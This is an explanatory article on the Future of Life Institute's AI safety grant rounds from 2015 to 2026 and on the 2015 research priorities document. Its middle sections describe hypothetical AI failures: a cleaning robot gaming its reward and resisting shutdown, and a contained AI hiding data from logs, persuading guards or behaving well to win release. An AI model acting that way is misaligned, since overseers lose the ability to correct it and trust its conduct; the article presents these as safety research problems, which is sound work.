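# The Future of Life Institute's AI safety grant rounds, 2015 to 2026

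## The Future of Life Institute and its grant rounds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), away from large-scale harm. It lobbies governments, runs campaigns and conferences, and funds researchers and other charities. In 2015 it held the first open, peer-reviewed grant competition for AI safety research. It held a second in 2018, and in the 2020s it added fellowships for young researchers and calls for proposals on subjects from nuclear war to the concentration of power.

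For each round, FLI published a description of the research it wanted, and the description kept changing. The 2015 description was unusually important. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that helped fund that round, regarded it as the first set of grants explicitly meant to support mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI's list of topics was therefore probably the first outline of the subject that many applicants had seen with funding available. It is much harder to tell how much additional research the grants produced, because professors who won them may well have intended to do the work anyway.

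Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March, while FLI's *Our history* dates it to May, with a launch event at MIT. The same five still make up the board. At first they and a handful of volunteers did nearly everything unpaid, and FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, according to its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million.

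### Conference, letter, pledge

FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for it. The 79 attendees included the three founders of DeepMind and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. FLI kept the press out, and nobody could pass on what a speaker had said without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on law and ethics, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become far more capable than humans. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

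The conference produced an open letter and a longer document of research priorities. The letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Its wording is mild, mentioning "potential pitfalls" but neither human extinction nor loss of control over machines, and this probably helped it attract such a varied group of signatories. They included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year.

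On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the press release, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted, and he added that he agreed with them. FLI later also said that agreement among researchers had moved Musk to give. The letter gave him a public reason, but the conference in Puerto Rico looks like the better explanation. Musk had attended it and signed the letter himself. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Musk already advised, linked the pledge to his part in the conference, and Open Philanthropy likewise credited the conference with allowing FLI to raise the money.

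FLI opened its competition before the end of January, using much graver language than the letter had. It told applicants that building AI at or above the human level would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. Thirteen of the people in the conference's group photograph went on to lead projects that won grants in July, so some of the winners had already been thinking about the subject before there was any grant to apply for. In a field that small, the overlap is no sign of favouritism.

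### How a grant competition works

A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public call that says what research it will pay for and how it will judge applications. The 2015 call, FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), followed the pattern of the large American science agencies:

1. By 1 March, applicants for an ordinary project sent in a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae.
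2. A panel that FLI had assembled screened the summaries and invited some applicants to go further.
3. By 17 May, those applicants submitted a full proposal of up to 15 pages, with a detailed budget and a list of all their other funding, current and pending.
4. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A panel of scientists then met, ranked them and adjusted budgets.
5. FLI announced the awards on 1 July, for work that could begin in September and last up to three years.

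The short first stage takes an applicant perhaps a day or two, while a full proposal can take weeks. This matters in a new field, where people cannot easily guess their chances of getting a grant.

FLI paid the winners through a donor-advised fund, which is an account inside a larger charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FLI recommended grants, and the foundation sent the money to each researcher's institution. The institution could take at most 15 per cent for overheads, the general costs of buildings and administration. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI told applicants to expect a yearly review, after which a committee might raise, cut or stop the later instalments. FLI kept almost all of these arrangements in 2018.

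### How categories act on research

A call for proposals divides a subject into categories, and these can affect research in three quite different ways.

In 2015 FLI would consider only work on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. Alongside its four technical headings (verification, validity, security and control), it invited work on the labour market, legal liability for autonomous machines and summer schools for graduate students. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which research was eligible. For the next round, FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) kept the rule against capability research and added that a project must be relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can, or can learn to, outperform humans on all cognitive tasks. An economist studying how warehouse robots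 affect wages could have competed in 2015, but in 2018 would have had to explain why the study was a necessary step towards safe AGI.

Categories also guide the choice among eligible proposals. In 2015, FLI told applicants that it expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education. For 2018 it expected to spend 70 per cent on computer science and neighbouring technical fields and 30 per cent on everything else. It called these shares rough and said that the final split would depend on the quality of applications. The 2015 round was firmer about large grants of up to $1.5 million for founding research centres, which FLI offered only for centres on AI policy and forecasting. Any such award would therefore go to policy, however good the computer scientists' proposals were. Guidance like this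 can change research before FLI awards any grants, because applicants write their proposals to fit the criteria.

Researchers can also relabel existing work to fit a category. Someone with a long-running project on software testing, for example, can describe it as AI safety, win a grant and carry on as before. FLI anticipated this in its F.A.Q., which included a question from an imagined applicant hoping to "repackage" a mainstream research programme. FLI answered that it would not fund this "fishing for money", nor renew a grant it had made by mistake. It also wanted to fund work that would otherwise not be done. It wrote that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, DARPA (the US military's research agency) or a company's laboratory.

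This rule is hard to apply, though, because FLI also told reviewers to weigh a team's qualifications for the topic and asked applicants how the project fitted into their present research. A strong application was therefore bound to resemble the applicant's existing work. In a 15-page application, an honest extension of old work can look much the same as a clever relabelling of it.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy guessed at the counterfactual effect of the grants, meaning the difference between what happened with them and what would have happened without them. It thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but far from clear that most would have. Its staff were unusually well placed to judge, because they had seen all the proposals and sat in on the final panel meeting. But they were also explaining a grant of their own, before any of the research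 had produced results. Open Philanthropy did not consider the possibility of other funding a major concern, because it also hoped to encourage talented people to stay with the subject, a benefit that does not depend on whether each project was new.

### The rounds from 2015 to 2026

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made FLI a very large gift with no conditions. Part of the gift serves as an endowment, which FLI can draw on year after year. The table is based mainly on the list of programmes in FLI's *Grantmaking work*. "Not listed" means that FLI gives no figure there.

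| Year | Round | Donor | Sum | Awards | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI Safety Grant Program | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy | About $7 million announced, $6.5 million later recorded | 37 | Keeping AI robust and beneficial |
| 2018 | AGI Safety Grant Program | Elon Musk | $2 million | 10 | Safe and beneficial AGI |
| 2021 to 2026 | PhD and postdoctoral fellowships | Vitalik Buterin | Part of a $25 million multi-year programme | Not listed | AI existential safety (research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on preventing it) |
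| 2022 | Nuclear War Research | FLI's own funds | $3 million | 10 | Humanitarian impacts of nuclear war |
| 2024 | Grants for problem-solving AI | FLI's own funds | Not listed | 16 | Using AI safely on specific, stubborn problems facing humanity |
| 2024 | AI-driven power concentration | FLI's own funds | Not listed | 13 | How to mitigate it |
| 2024 to 2025 | US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships | FLI's own funds | Not listed | Not listed | AI governance between the two countries |
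| 2021 to 2025 | Yearly grants outside the calls | FLI's own funds | Not listed | 38 | Various, mostly support for organisations |

FLI took no fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026. Its *Fellowships* said that FLI was pausing to reassess the programme, and gave no restart date.

The early rounds are the best known, but they were small by FLI's later standards. According to FLI's *Finances*, it gave $26.7 million to charitable organisations in 2025 alone, about three times what the 2015 and 2018 competitions awarded combined. Much of the later money pays for things other than research, such as public outreach and advocacy, so the two sums are not directly comparable.

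### Where Musk's $10 million went

Most of the pledge can be traced to the first two rounds, but a couple of million dollars cannot.

Musk contributed up to $6 million to the 2015 round, which FLI had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Projects that needed only one or two years of funding left money unassigned in the later years, so FLI would have struggled to spend the full amount. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made room for the short ones. It also persuaded some other applicants to spread their budgets over more years.

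FLI has given several totals for the round. It announced "about $7 million" in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and put $7.1 million in its annual report, though the 37 awards itemised there add up to $6,704,830. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. Some of the drop may come from grants that the yearly review cut short, or from awards that the winners never took up. That would fit FLI's current list, which has 34 entries for the round instead of the 37 announced, but FLI does not explain the difference. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's share leaves between $5.3 million and $5.9 million from Musk, depending on the total used.

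The 2018 figures are more consistent. The ten awards that Conn (2018) listed for FLI in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* total within $40 of $2 million. Conn stated that both rounds were part of the original $10 million pledge. Together, the rounds account for $7.3 million to $7.9 million of that pledge.

That leaves $2.1 million to $2.7 million unaccounted for. In July 2015 FLI had planned to spend a "remaining $4M" on whichever areas turned out most promising, and the 2018 round used half of that. Running costs probably don't explain the gap, judging by 2015, when 89 per cent of FLI's spending went to the research grants and at most 2 per cent to peer review. Musk may not have paid the whole pledge. According to a press report of January 2019, reposted by the blog Socialism or Your Money Back (2019), Tegmark received $9 million from Musk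 for research at FLI. If that second-hand figure is right, Musk paid $1 million less than he pledged, and $1.1 million to $1.7 million of what he paid went to something other than the awards on the two lists.

The Musk Foundation gave away less than $500,000 a year on average between 2002 and 2015, Quartz found, and its assets fell to $57,000 in 2015, so the first $2 million instalment almost certainly reached FLI's programme by another route. The payments cannot be traced further through the donor-advised fund, because a charity that hosts such funds publishes the grants it makes but not which donor's account each one came from.

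## The 2015 research priorities document: verification, validity, security and control

The research priorities document that accompanied FLI's open letter gave examples of the work the letter advocated and supplied the four technical headings in the 2015 call. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first draft with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. FLI's text dated 23 January 2015 also lists people who gave feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

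### The short term and the long term

The first half of the document covers AI that existed or would soon exist, such as self-driving cars and trading systems. The second half covers systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

Economics, law and ethics appear only in the short-term half. The authors wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect wages and inequality. They doubted that GDP per head would still be a good measure of prosperity in a heavily automated economy. They also suggested studying groups who have not needed to work, such as ancient aristocrats and many present-day citizens of Qatar, to find out why some flourish.

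The document's best-known legal example concerns self-driving cars. If these cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits from the families of those who still died and no thanks from the people saved, who would not know the cars had saved them. Other questions were whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and how AI's ability to interpret emails and camera footage should interact with the right to privacy.

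The document's long-term half covers only computer science. The lack of policy research is a large gap, since governments would presumably have at least as much to decide about superhuman AI as about self-driving cars.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A modest investment makes sense if the chance of superhuman AI is merely non-negligible. Confident dismissals of new technology have a poor record (the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933), as do confident predictions that human-level AI was near. The insurance comparison works well against someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible, but less well against someone who thinks it is far off, because an insurance policy pays out after a fire, whereas research from 2015 might not apply to machines designed decades later. They did not answer this objection,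 but some of their long-term topics extend short-term ones and would be useful either way.

### Four headings and one robot

Each heading covers a different way in which an AI system can fail to perform as its builders want.

| Heading | Question | Short-term subjects | Long-term subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about software, robots and learning algorithms | Systems that modify themselves |
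| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Faulty specifications, machine ethics | Value alignment, reward manipulation, generalisation, theory of reasoning |
| Security | How can I prevent manipulation by unauthorised parties? | Hacking, malware, trust between networked systems | Containers for dangerous AI |
| Control | I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | Handing over between machine and human | Corrigibility, resource acquisition, intelligence explosion |

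"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for picking up dirt. The same robot can illustrate verification, security and control.

### Verification

Engineers verify a program by proving that it meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what it must do. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses seL4 as its main example. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers had checked it mathematically to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

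Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave the general form of such a result for an AI system as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." The result must hold in every environment that satisfies φ. For the robot, φ might be that every staircase has a gate, and ψ that the robot never falls downstairs.

Proofs about a whole robot are hard, so the authors hoped to build them from proofs about its parts. Suppose one module guarantees that the robot turns back while it still has enough charge to travel 20 metres, and another guarantees a route to the charger of no more than 20 metres. Together they guarantee that the robot reaches the charger. The authors acknowledged that nobody had the formal "algebra" needed to explore and rank designs for more complicated agents.

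Verification is also harder for a robot than for most ordinary software, because the robot has to work in a house its designers have never seen, whereas a programmer knows how the computer running a program works. The designers can still prove that the robot acts correctly given its information, for instance that it stops whenever its sensors report a drop, but this doesn't prove that the sensors are right.

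The other difficulty is learning. The document mentions "probably approximately correct" bounds, which guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trained system will have an error rate of at most ε. In the simplest case, the system picks one of N possible rules, at least one of which is perfect, and the guarantee requires about (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)) training examples. If the robot's dirt detector has a million on-off settings, N is 2 to the power of a million, and its makers would need about 69 million labelled patches of floor to be 99 per cent sure of an error rate of at most 1 per cent. Even then, the guarantee would hold only for floors drawn from the same distribution as the training patches, so it might not apply in a house with unfamiliar carpets.

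The long-term half adds the problem of a system that rewrites itself. Suppose the robot may install an improved version of its own software, but only after proving that the new version will still keep off the stairs. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, described how such a machine would ideally reason that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that its successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Kurt Gödel's work rules out this argument in its simple form. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the robot could not certify a successor that relied on an equally strong system of proof. In 2015 it was unclear whether anyone could get around this, or whether less strict kinds of proof would run into the same problem.

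### Validity

A verified system can still behave badly. The authors described two ways for this to happen, the second of which has two versions.

In the first case, the system violates ψ because the assumption φ is false. For example, the robot falls because someone left the stair gate open, even though the proof was correct for a house where the gate is closed.

In the second, the system satisfies ψ but people still dislike the result, sometimes because the designers made a false assumption. Suppose they assumed that every loose object on the floor was rubbish and required the robot to pick up every loose object. The requirement would be harmless if the assumption were true, but the robot would also meet it by picking up an earring.

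In the other version, ψ itself is wrong, as in the vacuum cleaner example. This comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The designer scores the robot by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt and a full clean takes half an hour. A robot that cleans the room and stops scores 100. If dumping takes no time, a robot that dumps the dirt back on the floor after each clean can collect it 16 times and score 1,600.

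Bad measures like this tempt designers because they are convenient. In an older version of the example, from *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined an agent that brings in a load of dirt every morning to clean up. They noted that weighing the dirt is easier than determining how clean the floor is.

To fix this, *Intelligent Agents* proposes rewarding the result, for example with one point for each clean square of floor at each moment, so that dumping dirt loses points. Someone still has to decide whether a robot that does a mediocre job all day is better than one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, because both can get the same average score.

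Engineers cannot prove that they have chosen the right specification ψ, because a proof would need a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare it with, and nobody has one. This makes validity harder to fund than verification, since reviewers can check a proof but have to use their own judgment to decide whether a specification captures what people want.

Validity became the largest and most varied heading in the long-term half. It includes *generalisation*, or how a concept learned in one setting carries over to very different ones. A cleaning robot that learned what dirt is in kitchens might empty the flowerpots in a greenhouse. Another topic is *reward manipulation*. If the robot's reward comes from a dirt sensor, it may earn more by pressing the sensor against its own full dust bag than by cleaning.

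*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also covers value alignment. It suggests that writing down everything people care about might be impractical, and gives the example of turning a whole body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Even a perfect literal translation would be unsatisfactory, because legislators write laws for readers who will apply them flexibly. One alternative in the paper is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they act. A robot that saw its owner step carefully around a half-finished jigsaw might infer that it should leave the pieces alone.

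Finally, the authors classed abstract work on the theory of reasoning as validity research, including how an agent should reason about a world that includes it. This work is less directly connected to unwanted behaviour, and they said only that better foundations "may" make very capable systems more reliable and predictable.

### Security

The document's short-term security priorities are mostly ordinary computer security applied to AI. An intruder could steer a household robot into a vase or steal its map of the house. The document calls for hardware and software without flaws like Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two then-recent vulnerabilities in widely used software. It also proposes using machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware, and studying how networked AI systems should decide which others to trust.

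The definition of security in the research priorities document covers attacks that exploit what a system has learned, but the document does not mention any. In such an attack, someone might print a pattern on a rug that makes a cleaning robot's dirt detector register a clean floor, without breaking into the robot.

For the long term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" added a different problem, containment. If nobody has solved validity and control, researchers may need to test an AI system inside a "container" that limits its effects on the outside world. For the robot, this might be a locked room with no network connection. If general-purpose containers proved too difficult, the document suggested designing a system and its container together, so that the container could allow for that system's strengths and weaknesses.

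### Control

Control research deals with systems whose builders have made a mistake. For the short term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses control of vehicles and weapons. It distinguishes keeping a person "in the loop", which usually means that the machine waits for approval, from keeping one "on the loop", where the machine acts by itself but a person watches and can step in. Because a machine that asked about every decision would be useless, the paper also calls for research on which decisions most deserve human attention.

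In the long term, a system might resist correction because being switched off would interfere with its goal, even if it had no survival instinct. In one version of the textbook example, a cleaning robot runs for 1,000 time steps on a floor of two squares and earns a point for each clean square at each step. If dirt keeps settling and the owner switches the robot off at step 400, the robot loses up to 1,200 points. A robot that could foresee this and chose its actions only by their score would keep the owner from reaching its switch. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not behave this way, and suggested looking for utility functions under which a system would not try to avoid being shut down or repurposed.

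They raised a similar worry about agents acquiring resources, since more information, safety and freedom of action are useful for almost any goal. Agents may also tend to make their surroundings suit them better, which is called "stabilisation". For example, the robot might lock the front door to keep out muddy shoes.

One possible remedy was a goal with limited scope, such as one that covers a single room. Another was to make the system value the future much less than the present. If each step's points counted for half as much as the previous step's, a point earned ten steps ahead would be worth less than a thousandth of a point earned now, and the system would rarely gain from elaborate long-term schemes. But the robot would also have little reason to recharge before its battery ran out.

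"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" ends with the intelligence explosion. It quotes a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members were mostly sceptical of the idea but still thought more research worthwhile. Quoting them was shrewd, because the document needed support from mainstream researchers.

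### Problems that fit two headings

The four areas overlap. The document describes security against low-level attacks as "closely tied to verifiability", since an intruder often gets in through a bug that a proof would have exposed. Containers fit badly under security, which the document defines as preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties, because a container protects people from the system itself and matters most when validity or control has failed.

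The long-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" refers to guarantees for machine learning as a subject already covered under short-term validity, but the passage is under short-term verification. The error is probably left over from an earlier draft, before the passage was moved, and it survived into the published article. It is an understandable mistake, since guaranteeing that a dirt detector will work is a matter of verification, while its failure on unfamiliar carpets is a matter of validity, because an assumption has turned out to be false.

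Control also depends on validity. A perfect specification would include letting the owner switch the robot off, but the designers probably can't write one, so control has to be a separate subject.

The headings make more sense as successive lines of defence than as separate problems. Engineers try to specify the right behaviour, prove that the system has it, keep intruders from changing it, and make sure they can still correct their mistakes. The overlaps between headings probably did little harm to applicants, who could choose whichever heading suited them. They matter more to anyone who totals the grants under each heading to see which problems FLI funded, because a project on containing a misaligned system would count as security.

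### Software engineering and MIRI's agenda

The first two headings came from software engineering. According to the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation in 1984 with almost the same pair of questions as the priorities document, which gives no source for them.

The meanings of verification and validation changed slightly in the AI document. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) reprints an explanation that its author drafted for NASA in the 1990s. In it, verification includes testing and inspection, and validation means checking that the specification captures the customer's needs, often through prototypes and user trials. The AI document put more weight on formal proof. It also widened validation, since the "unwanted behaviors and consequences" of an AI system may affect people who never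 bought it.

The NASA author explained the distinction, then advised practitioners to forget it and think of the techniques as a toolbox. The author added that definitions relying on a specification made little sense for climate models, which have no detailed specification. The same objection applies to many systems that learn from data. But the author also blamed most software-related accidents on failures of validation, where developers had not anticipated some situation. That supports the attention FLI's document gave to validity.

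Much of the long-term half came from MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein had organised their agenda around three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. FLI's document took over most of their topics and rearranged them:

- Reasoning about smarter successors went under verification.
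- Realistic models of the world, decision theory, reasoning about unproved mathematical facts, and learning human values went under validity.
- Corrigibility, and goals that limit a system's impact, went under control.

Eight of the document's 95 references are papers written at least partly by MIRI researchers, and all eight appear in the long-term half. The document states MIRI's argument less forcefully than MIRI did. Soares and Fallenstein held that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with human interests, and that in safety-critical applications the theory must be developed before the system is built. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that "it has been argued" that capable systems would be hard to control, and they welcomed experiments alongside theory.

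MIRI then cited the document in its own application. The technical part of its 2015 grant abstract, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program*, begins with the research that the priorities document called for. MIRI had helped to write the description it was applying under, so its agreement with it is not evidence that FLI changed its plans. Russell was in a similar position, since the document cites five works that he wrote or co-wrote, including both of its references on inverse reinforcement learning. The document therefore recorded existing research programmes as well as proposing new ones.

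### Deep learning

The phrase "deep learning" does not appear in the January document, although deep learning was behind the recent successes in speech recognition and image classification praised on its first page. Deep learning trains neural networks, large webs of simple numerical units, by adjusting the connections between the units. One sentence in the document mentions earlier work on verifying neural networks.

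The omission weakens some parts of the document more than others. The document describes an agent with separate modules, including one for predictions and another for a utility function. In a large neural network, these functions can be mixed together across millions of connections, so engineers cannot easily prove properties of each part and combine the results. They also may not find a utility function to inspect or rewrite.

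The questions under validity and control depend much less on how a machine works. A neural network trained to vacuum by rewarding it for collecting dirt could also learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. The four headings have therefore stayed relevant longer than many of the methods under them.

### The published article and the longer survey

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published a revised version in *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015, months after FLI had announced the grants, so the applicants had worked from the earlier text. They kept the four headings but cut a passage on numerical methods and a list of techniques for machine ethics. In describing inverse reinforcement learning in January, they had assumed that the observed person was a reinforcement learner, someone who learns by trial and reward. In the article they assumed only a "rational or nearly rational" actor. On autonomous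 weapons, they replaced the question of how armies should distribute responsibility with the question of how responsibility could "remain associated with specific human actors".

The tone changes most in the conclusion. By then critics had called the agenda "anti-AI". The authors "vigorously" contested this description and added that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that their work has a beneficial impact. The words "aligned with human interests", which had closed the January text, disappeared.

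A companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, is more than three times as long as the priorities document and discusses superintelligence much more openly. It addresses "potential grantees" directly, and its writers thanked MIRI for its technical agenda. It keeps the four headings and much of the original wording but adds many specific questions, so an applicant could find a nearly ready-made project in it.

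The additions are most detailed under security. The writers proposed software containers, tripwires that would shut a system down if it used memory or communication channels in unexpected ways, and exercises in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a guard into releasing it. They asked whether an AI could hide information from its own log files by inserting unusual control characters. They also feared that a confined system might behave well just to earn its release. They suggested studying which designs would let people read a system's goals and beliefs from outside.

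The added detail made the overlaps between categories more obvious. Self-modifying systems now appear under both verification and validity, because a machine that rewrites itself must preserve its goals as well as its correctness. Determining a system's goals from outside appears under both security and control. Only one item covers deep learning, specifically how its "discontinuity/instability" might affect agents that learn from rewards.

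The survey also reports an argument that would have ruled out much of the research it describes elsewhere. On this view, the control problem becomes a different kind of problem once AI is more capable than people, so experiments on weaker systems cannot settle whether a solution will work, and researchers should build deductive arguments before testing them. This is a good reason to distrust a safety method that has worked only on weak systems. But such experiments can still be useful, since a method that fails even on a weak system is unlikely to control a superintelligence.

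The survey partly filled the gap in the long-term half's coverage of subjects outside computer science. Its forecasting chapter includes questions about how well large projects can keep secrets and when governments might nationalise or ban AI research. A short policy chapter uses as one model the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Mallah (2017) drew heavily on the priorities document for another FLI map of the field.

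## The 2015 competition: from about 300 proposals to 37 grants

The priorities document set out the problems FLI wanted people to work on, but rules about budgets and timing that had little to do with AI also affected which problems received money and how much. About 300 people and teams applied by the March deadline, as Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015). FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals and announced 37 awards on 1 July.

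According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the applicants requested $105 million. About one in eight won a grant, and the average award was roughly half the size of the average request, so FLI awarded about $1 for every $16 requested.

### Who could apply, and for what

FLI offered two kinds of research grant. A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 paid a small team to work on one problem for up to three years. A centre grant of $500,000 to $1.5 million paid for founding a research centre on AI policy and forecasting, though another copy of the call on FLI's website gives the maximum as $2 million. A centre could pass money on to other institutions, which FLI discouraged for projects. Centre applicants could also expect substantial comments on their first submission, while other applicants generally got none.

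The Future of Life Institute's FAQ said applicants needed no academic credentials or publications, although reviewers would consider qualifications. Independent researchers could ask an established nonprofit to administer their grants. FLI would invite no more than one full proposal from any investigator or "closely associated group". It apparently applied this rule loosely, since MIRI won two grants, one for its mathematical research and one for AI Impacts, a forecasting project.

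### The two tests

Reviewers rated proposals on how "topical" and how "impactful" they were.

To count as on topic, a proposal had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial. The Future of Life Institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Research on existing systems could also get priority if it was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution. This condition was broad, because researchers can describe almost any method of making software more reliable as a first step towards making advanced AI reliable.

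The second test was expected benefit per dollar. FLI listed eight things for reviewers to consider, including originality, feasibility, the team's qualifications, the effect on the applicant's career and plans for telling the public about the results. Long shots were acceptable because reviewers were to multiply the chance of success by the importance of success. A project with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem could tie with one certain to solve a problem a tenth as important.

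Dividing benefit by cost favours small budgets. A $400,000 proposal had to offer four times the benefit of a $100,000 proposal to score as well, and few research projects become four times as valuable with four times the money.

The same reasoning leads to FLI's rule that a good candidate for an ordinary funder would generally be a poor candidate for its grants, since a grant achieves little if it replaces someone else's. Francesca Rossi, a winner who was then president of the main international AI conference organisation, said the programme filled a gap in research funding. Some awards are hard to reconcile with the rule, though. A conventional agency might well have funded the work of Andre Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who won $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

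### Choosing the finalists

The first stage eliminated about 225 of the 300 applicants, and about half of the remaining 75 or so won grants. The first-stage reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some experts from industry. FLI kept their names secret, as scientific funders usually do.

Open Philanthropy, which was considering whether to add money, had one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, join the review panel. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy, he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage, and ten did. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

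It saw the four awards as a sign that Amodei had improved the process. The awards also suggest that the first stage was somewhat unreliable. Four of the ten proposals that FLI would probably have discarded won grants, a success rate not far below that of finalists as a whole. But ten proposals is a small sample, and Amodei may have argued for the same proposals again at the second stage.

### Pressure to ask for less

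After the first stage, FLI emailed the finalists and urged them to cut their budgets. The email appears in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. FLI wrote that it expected a "much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and another significant increase at $100,000. Open Philanthropy summarised this as advice that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

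The first consolation FLI offered was that its money would go further than a federal grant, because it capped overheads at 15 per cent. At a university that normally adds 50 per cent for overheads, research with direct costs of $200,000 would cost a federal agency $300,000 but FLI at most $230,000. But the university has to cover the difference, and some applicants were unsure when, or whether, to negotiate this with their institutions.

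The second was that winners of small grants might get follow-up grants, which FLI hoped to offer "in the near future". FLI's next competition, in 2018, was much smaller and narrower.

The final budgets were much lower than the original call had suggested. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range, and the largest, to Stuart Russell, was $342,727. Five were between $98,000 and $101,000, which suggests applicants were aiming for the figure in the email. Another seven were exactly $200,000. The panel could adjust budgets, so it may have set some of these round numbers.

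Many of the projects received about $60,000 a year for three years. Open Philanthropy noted that this was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Grace explained that her $49,310 would pay for a part-time researcher for another year, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The same amount might not justify writing a 15-page proposal for a professor with a laboratory to run, though.

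Several finalists told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Those it spoke to stayed in, but some applicants from leading institutions, whose proposals it considered strong, withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have contributed, but had no chance to ask these applicants why they left. If it was right, the advice to ask for less tended to drive away the people with the best alternatives. That would have fitted FLI's wish to fund work that nobody else would, but it would also have somewhat lowered the quality of the applicant pool.

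### Spending $2 million a year

The requirement to spend Musk's money evenly over three years also meant that funding one-year projects could leave money unspent. If FLI had committed $1.6 million of the first year's money to three-year projects and $400,000 to one-year projects, and no new projects had started later, it would have paid out only $1.6 million in each of the next two years, leaving $800,000 of the $6 million unspent.

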